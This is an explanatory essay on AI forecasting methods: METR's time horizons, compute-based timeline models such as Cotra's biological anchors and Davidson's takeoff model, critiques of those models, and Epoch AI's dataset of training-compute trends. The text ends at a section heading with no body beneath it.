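METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026, under a title that described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on models' ability to do AI research. The update included much longer tasks, but *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the human times for these tasks are estimates. The time horizons of the strongest models therefore depend partly on guesses about how long people would take. METR also added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI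 evaluations, and its staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027. METR's original trend had pointed to 2030, so using an easily understood unit evidently did not make the forecast much more accurate.

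### How far the repairs go

The ECI and the time horizon allow comparisons between models that differ enormously in ability, which ordinary benchmarks don't. They postpone saturation for as long as someone can afford to make harder tests. METR also deals with part of the cheating problem by keeping some tasks private and having people review suspicious runs, whereas any faults in the ECI's component tests carry over into the ECI.

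Neither measure has a score that would indicate transformative AI. METR's time horizon comes closer, because a month of human work is easier to imagine than a score of 180 points. But METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a month in most jobs involves colleagues, changing plans and results that are hard to grade. A model could reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace a worker in one of those jobs.

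Forecasters in 2018 had neither measure, and METR's time horizons go back only to models from 2019. It was reasonable then to prefer compute for a trend over several decades, and it still is for the decades before 2019. The case for compute is much weaker for recent models. For example, researchers needed benchmarks to find out that Gopher was no better than GPT-3 despite its extra compute.

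## Timeline models built on compute (2018–2026)

Some forecasters based their timelines on a compute target because benchmark scores don't show how close AI is to transforming the economy. They estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative system and how many a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required number. Moravec had reasoned this way about the speed a machine needs to run, and these forecasters applied the same reasoning to training.

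### Carey's milestones

Carey published a simple version in July 2018, two months after "AI and Compute". The brain estimates that AI Impacts had collected had a median of 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly what it would take to simulate the electrical behaviour of every neuron. Running such a simulation from birth to the age of 18 takes

10^18 × 18 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

or about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,860. That leaves a gap of about 3,500-fold, or 12 doublings, which OpenAI's trend would have closed in three and a half years. The trend slowed, however, and the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded is only about a sixth of Carey's milestone.

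An AI trained with the milestone amount of compute should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can, but only if it learns as efficiently as a person, starts with similar built-in knowledge and gets similar data. Carey's lowest estimate of the brain's speed, which came from Moravec, puts the compute for all 18 years at 200 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used nine times that and could only play Go. Either the estimate was too low or the program learned less efficiently than a child, and counting operations is not enough to tell which.

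Carey considered two harder milestones. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour per game. On the trend, enough compute to simulate a brain for that long would have been available after another 14 months. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons over a billion years, would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, far more than the trend could reach before the money ran out. Carey guessed that AI would need less than that, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm that evolution had to produce from scratch.

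### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, turned this kind of comparison into a probability model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked readers not to share its main graphs on social media because the draft might contain errors and its conclusions were not the foundation's official view. The report still became one of the most influential forecasts in the field.

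Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. But nobody knows what should count as "training" a brain, so she used six different answers, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from 2022, gives these medians for the compute required with 2020 algorithms:

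| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized neural network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized neural network | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

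The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The initial estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low because engineers' early designs seldom match nature's efficiency. The estimate also implied a substantial chance that a system with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would already have transformed the world. For evolution, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, which gives a total close to Carey's lower estimate.

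The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. Each assumes a model that does about as many operations as the brain in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. Training compute is then roughly

operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

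The number of data points comes from scaling laws. Cotra assumed that it grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, largely because of the results of Kaplan and colleagues.

The length of a data point is much harder to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience a model needs before it is possible to determine in training whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that has to learn from the success or failure of long projects may get it only after weeks. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium one up to a million (about 12 days) and the long one up to a billion (about 32 years). Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

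The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, because it compares training to evolution, where an animal has to live for years before selection can act on its genes. It needs less compute than the long-horizon network because the genome has far fewer bytes than a brain-sized network has parameters.

### From operations to a date

The other half of the model estimates how much compute developers can afford. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

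These trends can be combined with the medium-horizon anchor to estimate a date. Suppose the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and better algorithms halve the compute required every 2.5 years.

1. In 2020, by Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP. After two halvings of the price it buys 4 × 10^17 in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
2. Algorithms have also halved the requirement twice by 2025, which makes the run equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods.
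3. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 19 million times as much, or 24.2 more doublings.
4. Cheaper chips add 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5. At 1.3 doublings a year, closing the gap takes 18.6 years, until about 2044.

The final run would cost about $630 billion. That is probably more than 1% of GDP, so the spending limit would push the date slightly later.

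In the full model, each anchor is a probability distribution rather than a single number. For each year, Cotra calculated the share of each distribution that lay below the affordable amount of compute, multiplied it by the anchor's weight, and added up the results. This gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

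Strictly, these are probabilities that someone could afford the compute. Cotra expected them to be too high for the next few years, because regulation, testing or a shortage of data might hold developers back, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another method by then.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. Her median moved to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

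Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022 mainly because she required less of the model. She had originally imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since this would soon produce systems that could do the rest. She also gave more weight to short horizons because programming seemed easier to learn from short tasks.

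She also found that her starting figure for operations per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. In the example above, correcting it brings the date forward by only about two and a half years. Errors in a starting point matter much less than errors in a growth rate, because growth-rate errors compound every year.

Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason to expect transformative AI later. She based the model's size on a comparison with the brain, then estimated how much data a model of that size needs. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, rather than to N^0.8, so the requirement rose. One reader objected that discovering a better way to train models could hardly make AI harder to build. The reader was right if the target is a level of performance, which can be reached with less compute under Chinchilla's rule. Cotra's conclusion follows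 only if the target is a brain-sized model trained in the best way. Another reader, commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised what turned out to be the more important question of whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested one year.

### Davidson's takeoff model

The trends in Cotra's model continue at the same rate however capable AI becomes. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. He measured the training needed for each level of automation in effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2022. In his model, training an AI that could automate the whole economy would take 10^36 effective FLOP. An AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value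 in 2020, would take 10^32, and one able to do 1% would take 10^30.

Crox (2025) explained this feedback in *Takeoff speeds update*. Investment pays for researchers and for computers to run experiments, which lead to better chips and algorithms. Developers can then train models with more effective compute, and those models add to the research workforce by taking over more research tasks. Investors also spend more once they see how valuable the technology is becoming.

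In the model, a parameter is set so that each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If inputs grow by 18% a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or about 23%. When AI systems do a large share of the research, inputs grow much faster than they could with human researchers alone, so efficiency also grows much faster.

Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from automating 20% of human jobs to automating all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The interactive version of his model put full automation in about 2040. But the model counts a task as automated once a company could profitably hand it to AI within a year of deciding to, even if none has. If businesses adopt AI slowly, the economic effect will come later than the model's date.

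### The Direct Approach

Davidson's model takes the amount of compute required for full automation as an input. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating that amount from scaling laws instead of from comparisons with the human brain, a method they called the Direct Approach.

It uses a model's excess loss, the part above the floor, which measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine rather than a person wrote the text. As excess loss falls, the judge has to read more to tell. If a model could write an entire scientific paper that no judge could distinguish from an expert's, it could presumably do the expert's work of writing such papers.

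Chinchilla's formula gives an excess loss of about 0.24 nats per token. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 that a text is machine-written needs ln 100, or about 4.6, nats of evidence, which about 19 tokens of Chinchilla's text would provide. To fool the judge for 100 tokens, a model's excess loss would have to fall to 0.046, about a fifth of Chinchilla's. Tenfold compute cuts excess loss by only about 30%, so that would take about 60,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Extending the passage to 1,000 tokens would multiply the requirement by another 5 million.

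People are much worse than a perfect judge at telling a model's writing from human writing, so Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a human judge would need longer passages, which lowers the estimate of the compute required. They regarded the result as an upper bound, because a model can be useful long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's.

Unlike the biological anchors, this method starts from measurements of actual language models. But it extrapolates a fitted curve across many orders of magnitude, and because the exponent is small, a slight error in the curve changes the answer enormously. Its users must also decide how long a passage must be to count as transformative, much as Cotra had to choose a horizon.

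### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought that no estimate of this kind could work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he used an imaginary dialogue with Moravec to argue that forecasters can't predict when AGI will arrive without knowing three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power on a graph, but they can't measure the growth of knowledge nearly as well, and almost nobody knows anything about how that growth changes the amount of computing power AGI needs.

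Yudkowsky also saw no reason why an artificial mind should need as much computation as a biological one. Neurons work in parallel but fire at most a few hundred times a second. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence in that time, and some problems take far less computation to solve sequentially. Evolution had also had little time to make human intelligence efficient.

Cotra had already answered part of this in her report, in a section on other routes to transformative AI. She argued that by the time a developer can afford one expensive route, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. The forecast therefore works as a soft upper bound on the date, even if the algorithm that succeeds is nothing like the methods of 2020. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the same position in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, describing the report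 as a way of bounding the date rather than pinpointing it.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. A bound holds only if the compute-heavy route would work, and he suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT probably would work, given decades of further innovation.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about what past forecasts showed. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict strong AI 30 years ahead, and noted that a 2020 report with a median forecast of 2050 fitted it exactly. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 2060 and that others who had read the same report had medians within 15 years. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that human-level AI was too remote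 to think about.

So far, the evidence favours Karnofsky on whether the route works, since models have improved far beyond GPT-3 by a path that Cotra would have recognised. But Cotra used the same numbers as both a soft upper bound and a median, which are different things. She acknowledged that other routes would make AI arrive sooner than the calculation implied, but she weighed this against reasons for delay and treated the calculation's result as a central estimate. Neither that judgement nor Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date came from the compute model. Yudkowsky was right that not knowing how fast algorithms improve could ruin a forecast, since this was the input that Cotra got most wrong.

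### Which inputs proved wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson had come fairly close on spending and the price of computation, although they had ignored that companies were also lengthening training runs. They were far off on algorithms, having assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year when it actually improved by about 200%, or threefold.

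Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not on a system nobody had built. Even the 16-month rate would have been much too slow.

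Crox reran Davidson's model with newer figures and also cut the compute requirement. The main corrections from these reviews and from Cotra's own 2022 update are:

| Input | Original assumption | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Effective compute, by Astral Codex Ten's comparison | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| Effective compute, by Crox's comparison | 2.5-fold a year | 12-fold a year |
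| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10^17 | nearly 10^18 |
| Effective FLOP for full automation | 10^36 | 2 × 10^32 |

The two comparisons give different growth rates, but in both, effective compute doubled two to three times as often as the forecasters had assumed. In the medium-horizon example, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress to threefold a year moves the date from 2044 to 2032.

The lower requirement is much more speculative. Crox estimated that the best models of 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Extrapolating from that point along Davidson's curve gives 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP for full automation. The 2.5% is a rough judgement based partly on METR's tests of research tasks, and Crox admitted that the true figure might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

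The faster growth rates alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower spending growth and different assumptions about current automation, which gave an average date of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this agrees with current opinion and took it as a sign that the model's structure was sound. The agreement is rather weak evidence, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same fast progress that Crox put into the model. Observers can now check the growth rates Cotra assumed, but they can't check how much compute transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

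The same essay tried to rule out some anchors using METR's time horizons. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, without being transformative, and few jobs require a single task lasting years. But METR's horizon is how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's is how much experience a model needs in training for each piece of feedback. A model might learn from short exercises and then complete long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out the short-horizon anchor.

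Critics had noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the report depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that its forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for the trends instead of probability distributions. As a result, her final distribution left out most of the uncertainty about growth rates, though it looked wide because the anchors varied so much. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

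### From compute requirements to measured speed-up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, kept effective compute in its forecasting model but estimated how much was needed from what AI systems could already do. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

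The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August the group was dissatisfied with this method because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They turned to revenue and to coding uplift, which they preferred. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. They extrapolated the uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help.

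METR provided a more direct measurement in November, when it found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Since new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guessed that the speedup in labour was now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold.

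Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's findings that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their methods gave these dates:

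- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement: July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation: late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report: mid-2028.
- Running the group's earlier model, but keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up: February 2027.

None of these forecasts starts from the brain. They also avoid the weakest step in Cotra's method, because a forecaster who can observe AI speeding up research doesn't have to guess how much compute that will take. But the dates are less independent than they look, because most of the evidence comes from one company over about a year. Lifland and colleagues also said their analysis of why the earlier model failed was highly preliminary. If the acceleration is only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, forecasters have much less of a speed-up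 to extrapolate.

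## Epoch's dataset and the three eras of compute growth (2022–2026)

Forecasts of AI progress based on how much compute developers can afford depend on how fast that amount grows. Until 2022, the usual source for the growth rate was a trend line OpenAI had fitted to 15 systems. In February of that year, Sevilla and colleagues published estimates for 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, a little over half the pace OpenAI had reported, and they divided its history into three eras. Epoch AI has kept adding to the dataset since.

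### Choosing and estimating 123 systems

The dataset covers what the researchers called milestone systems. Each had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on earlier work. It also had to be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a well-known product. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so the team used its judgement to choose among them.

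When a paper did not state its compute, the team estimated it using OpenAI's two methods, counting operations or working from chip time. The team often had to fill in missing details. Sevilla and colleagues explained in their summary that they sometimes guessed from a paper's year which GPU the laboratory had used, and often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of top speed. OpenAI had usually assumed 33%, which gives an estimate more than three times as high for the same chips and hours. As with OpenAI's estimates, though, errors of that size hardly change the growth rate.

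To find the growth rates, the team fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. It repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and used the spread of the results as the error range. The team also dropped five systems that used very little compute for their time, many of them from new areas such as poker.

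The choice of systems is a harder problem to fix. The sample over-represents famous work, which tends to be large, and it omits commercial systems whose makers published too little. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding lesser-known papers would shorten the recent doubling time, because the largest systems seemed to be growing more slowly than the rest.

### Three eras

| Period | Systems fitted | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
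|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months | 2.3-fold |

The paper rounds the first doubling time to 20 months in one place and 18 in another. Either is close to Moore's law.

The evidence for a change around 2010 is strong, since the error ranges for the doubling time before and after it are far apart. The exact date matters little, because starting the second era in 2012, the year of AlexNet, changes that era's doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months when all systems are included. The researchers preferred 2010 because others had trained neural networks on GPUs as early as 2006, and deep networks were producing excellent results on handwritten digits by 2010.

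"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" dates the start of the third era to DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Large companies had started to train a few systems with far more compute than the main trend predicted, while ordinary systems stayed on that trend. The paper's abstract puts the difference at 10 to 100 times, but its conclusion puts it at 100 to 1,000 times. The narrowing gap between the fitted trend lines helps explain the discrepancy, since it shrank from about 1,300-fold in 2016 to 30-fold in 2022. If both trends had continued, ordinary systems would have caught up around 2027.

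The summary also reports that compute had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010. The fitted line for all systems rises only about 60-million-fold, so the larger figure seems to come from comparing a small system from 2010 with the largest of 2022.

### Why OpenAI's trend was faster

Sevilla and colleagues checked their result against OpenAI's by fitting their own data over the same years, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. These are the doubling times in months:

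| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from September 2015) |

For the period OpenAI had studied, "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports a doubling time of 3.7 months based on 31 systems, very close to the 3.4 months OpenAI found with 15. OpenAI's small sample was therefore not the main reason it found a faster trend, and its estimate described that period fairly well.

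In the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part of it. This is possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. For all systems, the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. OpenAI's data ended just after the AlphaGo systems, which had used an unusually large amount of compute, and most of the systems that followed used much less.

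The researchers offered two interpretations. Either compute had followed a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed two trends, and a few systems trained with very large amounts of compute near the end of its chart had made the line steeper. They preferred the second, partly because a single trend fitted the years after 2017 badly. Alex Lyzhov had found in 2021 that the record for training compute had barely risen between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

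The growth trend among record-setting systems alone is just as sensitive to whether AlphaGo is included. The training compute record doubled about once a year from 2016 to 2022 if AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master are counted, but every seven and a half months, much as it had before, if they are left out.

### How separate was the large-scale trend?

The summary calls the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative" contributions. The team first picked out the large-scale systems by looking at the chart, then found a rule that selected them. Under this rule, a system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from around the same time.

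Many systems could have been classified as either large-scale or regular-scale. The paper lists 13, including OpenAI's Dota 2 system and its image generator DALL-E. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.54, the number of large-scale systems rose from 20 to 32, but their doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The doubling time for regular-scale systems rose from 6.0 to 6.7 months.

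This shows that the growth rate of the large-scale group does not depend much on the threshold, but not that the group was separate from the other systems. The rule selected 20 of 83 systems, or 24%. It would have selected nearly as many from a single trend with ordinary scatter, since about 22% of values in a bell curve lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average.

The better evidence for a separate group was the jump in record compute in late 2015 and the unusual budgets behind it. But the jump looks smaller in Epoch AI's later table of notable models, which lists the first AlphaGo at 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, not much more than the 3.0 × 10^20 of a language model from December 2014. The table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, about 250 times less than OpenAI's estimate. Epoch's figure may be lower because it leaves out the games the program played against itself, which took up most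 of its compute.

OpenAI's headline figure was that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Epoch's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero reduces that to about 1,400 times. OpenAI's growth rate changes less than its total, because Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which still implies a doubling every 3.5 months.

### The 2024 revision

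By May 2024 the dataset contained 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. Epoch AI found that the training compute of these models grew 4.1-fold a year, in line with its earlier result, and recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of recent growth.

Epoch also changed its definition of a frontier model, which is now one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This rule is simpler than a cut-off based on standard deviations, and the choice of ten hardly affects the growth rate. For any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.1 to 5.5 a year from 2010 to May 2024.

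The separate large-scale trend disappeared under this definition. Epoch instead described a single frontier that grew quickly until about 2018 and by 4.2-fold a year afterwards, or 3.3-fold if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are included. Applying the 2022 definition to the new data gave large-scale growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, whereas the paper had found 2.3-fold for 2016 to 2022. Epoch's database now uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, regardless of its age.

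Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This fits Hernandez's view that the growth after AlexNet was partly a one-time catch-up.

Language models went through a similar catch-up a few years later. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but they had started far below the biggest game-playing systems. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 reached the frontier. Treating the 9.5-fold trend as the pace of AI would have repeated the mistake people made with OpenAI's trend.

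### Growth estimates since 2022

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2022 paper | 2010 to early 2022 | 4.4-fold |
| Notable models, 2024 revision | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold |
| Frontier models, 2024 revision | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Notable models, later fit | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7-fold |
| Frontier language models, November 2026 | since 2020 | 5-fold |

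Estimates of the doubling time have stayed stable even though compute has grown so much. The last, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is 5.2 months. But the trend for notable models is a poor guide to the compute of any particular one. In the fit of 428 models up to September 2025, the release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. For July 2025 alone, the table includes xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 at 2.7 × 10^24, nearly 200 times less.

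Growth may also slow because training runs are nearing a practical limit on their length. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, so the lengthening should stop around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts total compute growth at 4.8-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, that would fall to about 3.4-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

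It is hard to tell whether the largest runs have kept to the trend since mid-2025. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. At fivefold annual growth, a run five times as large should have appeared by July 2026. Either companies have trained such models and outsiders can't estimate their compute, or the largest runs are growing more slowly.

### From one paper to a public database

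The spreadsheet behind the 2022 paper has become a database of more than 3,500 models that anyone can download. Epoch runs an automated web search every week to find new ones. Other researchers use the data too. In 2023, for example, Andrew Lohn used it and also found that frontier growth had slowed after about 2017. Epoch says that Stanford's AI Index and the British government cite its research. Policymakers who set a compute threshold need to know how many models it will cover, and Epoch projects those numbers up to 2030. It warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true count could easily be four times as high, because the database misses many smaller models.

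In the 2024 revision, Epoch justified this work by calling compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Like OpenAI's study, Epoch's does not test that claim.

### Estimating models whose makers say nothing

Most of the details the 2022 paper needed had been published. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, so Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time.

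Epoch used the GPT-4 estimate to check its growth rate. Growth of 4-fold a year from GPT-3 implies about 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and 5-fold growth implies 3 × 10^25. The GPT-4 estimate lies between the two. The check is weaker than it looks because Epoch's 90% range for an estimate this speculative extends 31-fold in each direction, so growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 1.3- to 15-fold a year. Growth rates from before GPT-3 would also have given a much wider range of predictions, since they ranged from 3.2-fold for notable models to 6.9-fold for the frontier.

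When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can work backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's manual describes the procedure:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Combine the results from many benchmarks with anything known about the developer's chips.

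Estimating a model's undisclosed compute from its benchmark scores assumes that it uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Suppose those models typically reach 60% on a test with 10^25 FLOP. A company whose methods are three times as efficient needs only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same score, but the estimate will still be 10^25. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but it has to judge the undisclosed model's efficiency without knowing its compute.

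Inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores also undermines one of the main reasons for using compute, its independence from benchmarks. If an analyst then plots scores against the inferred compute, the two will agree because the analyst assumed they would. Epoch tells users to leave such estimates out of any study of the relationship between scores and compute.

Companies occasionally give hints about their training compute. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a correction by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted. Epoch's table lists the model at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with that. In December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

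Epoch's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, has no compute estimate for many leading models, including GPT-5, every Gemini model after 1.5 Pro and every Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch could say only that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. The trend is fitted only to models with estimates, so recent growth rates increasingly describe the companies that publish details of their models. If the secretive companies scale at a different rate, the trend will be wrong, even with a larger database.

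Epoch has since begun to measure companies as well as models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Chip sales and data centres are harder to hide than the details of a training run. But a company's total capacity gives only a loose upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because final training runs take up a small share of it.

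## Dollars or operations as the measure of effort

Forecasters have usually measured the effort that goes into AI by counting operations, although spending is the obvious measure because companies budget in money. They prefer operations mainly because a dollar figure depends on prices, which change over time and differ between buyers.

### Why forecasters counted operations

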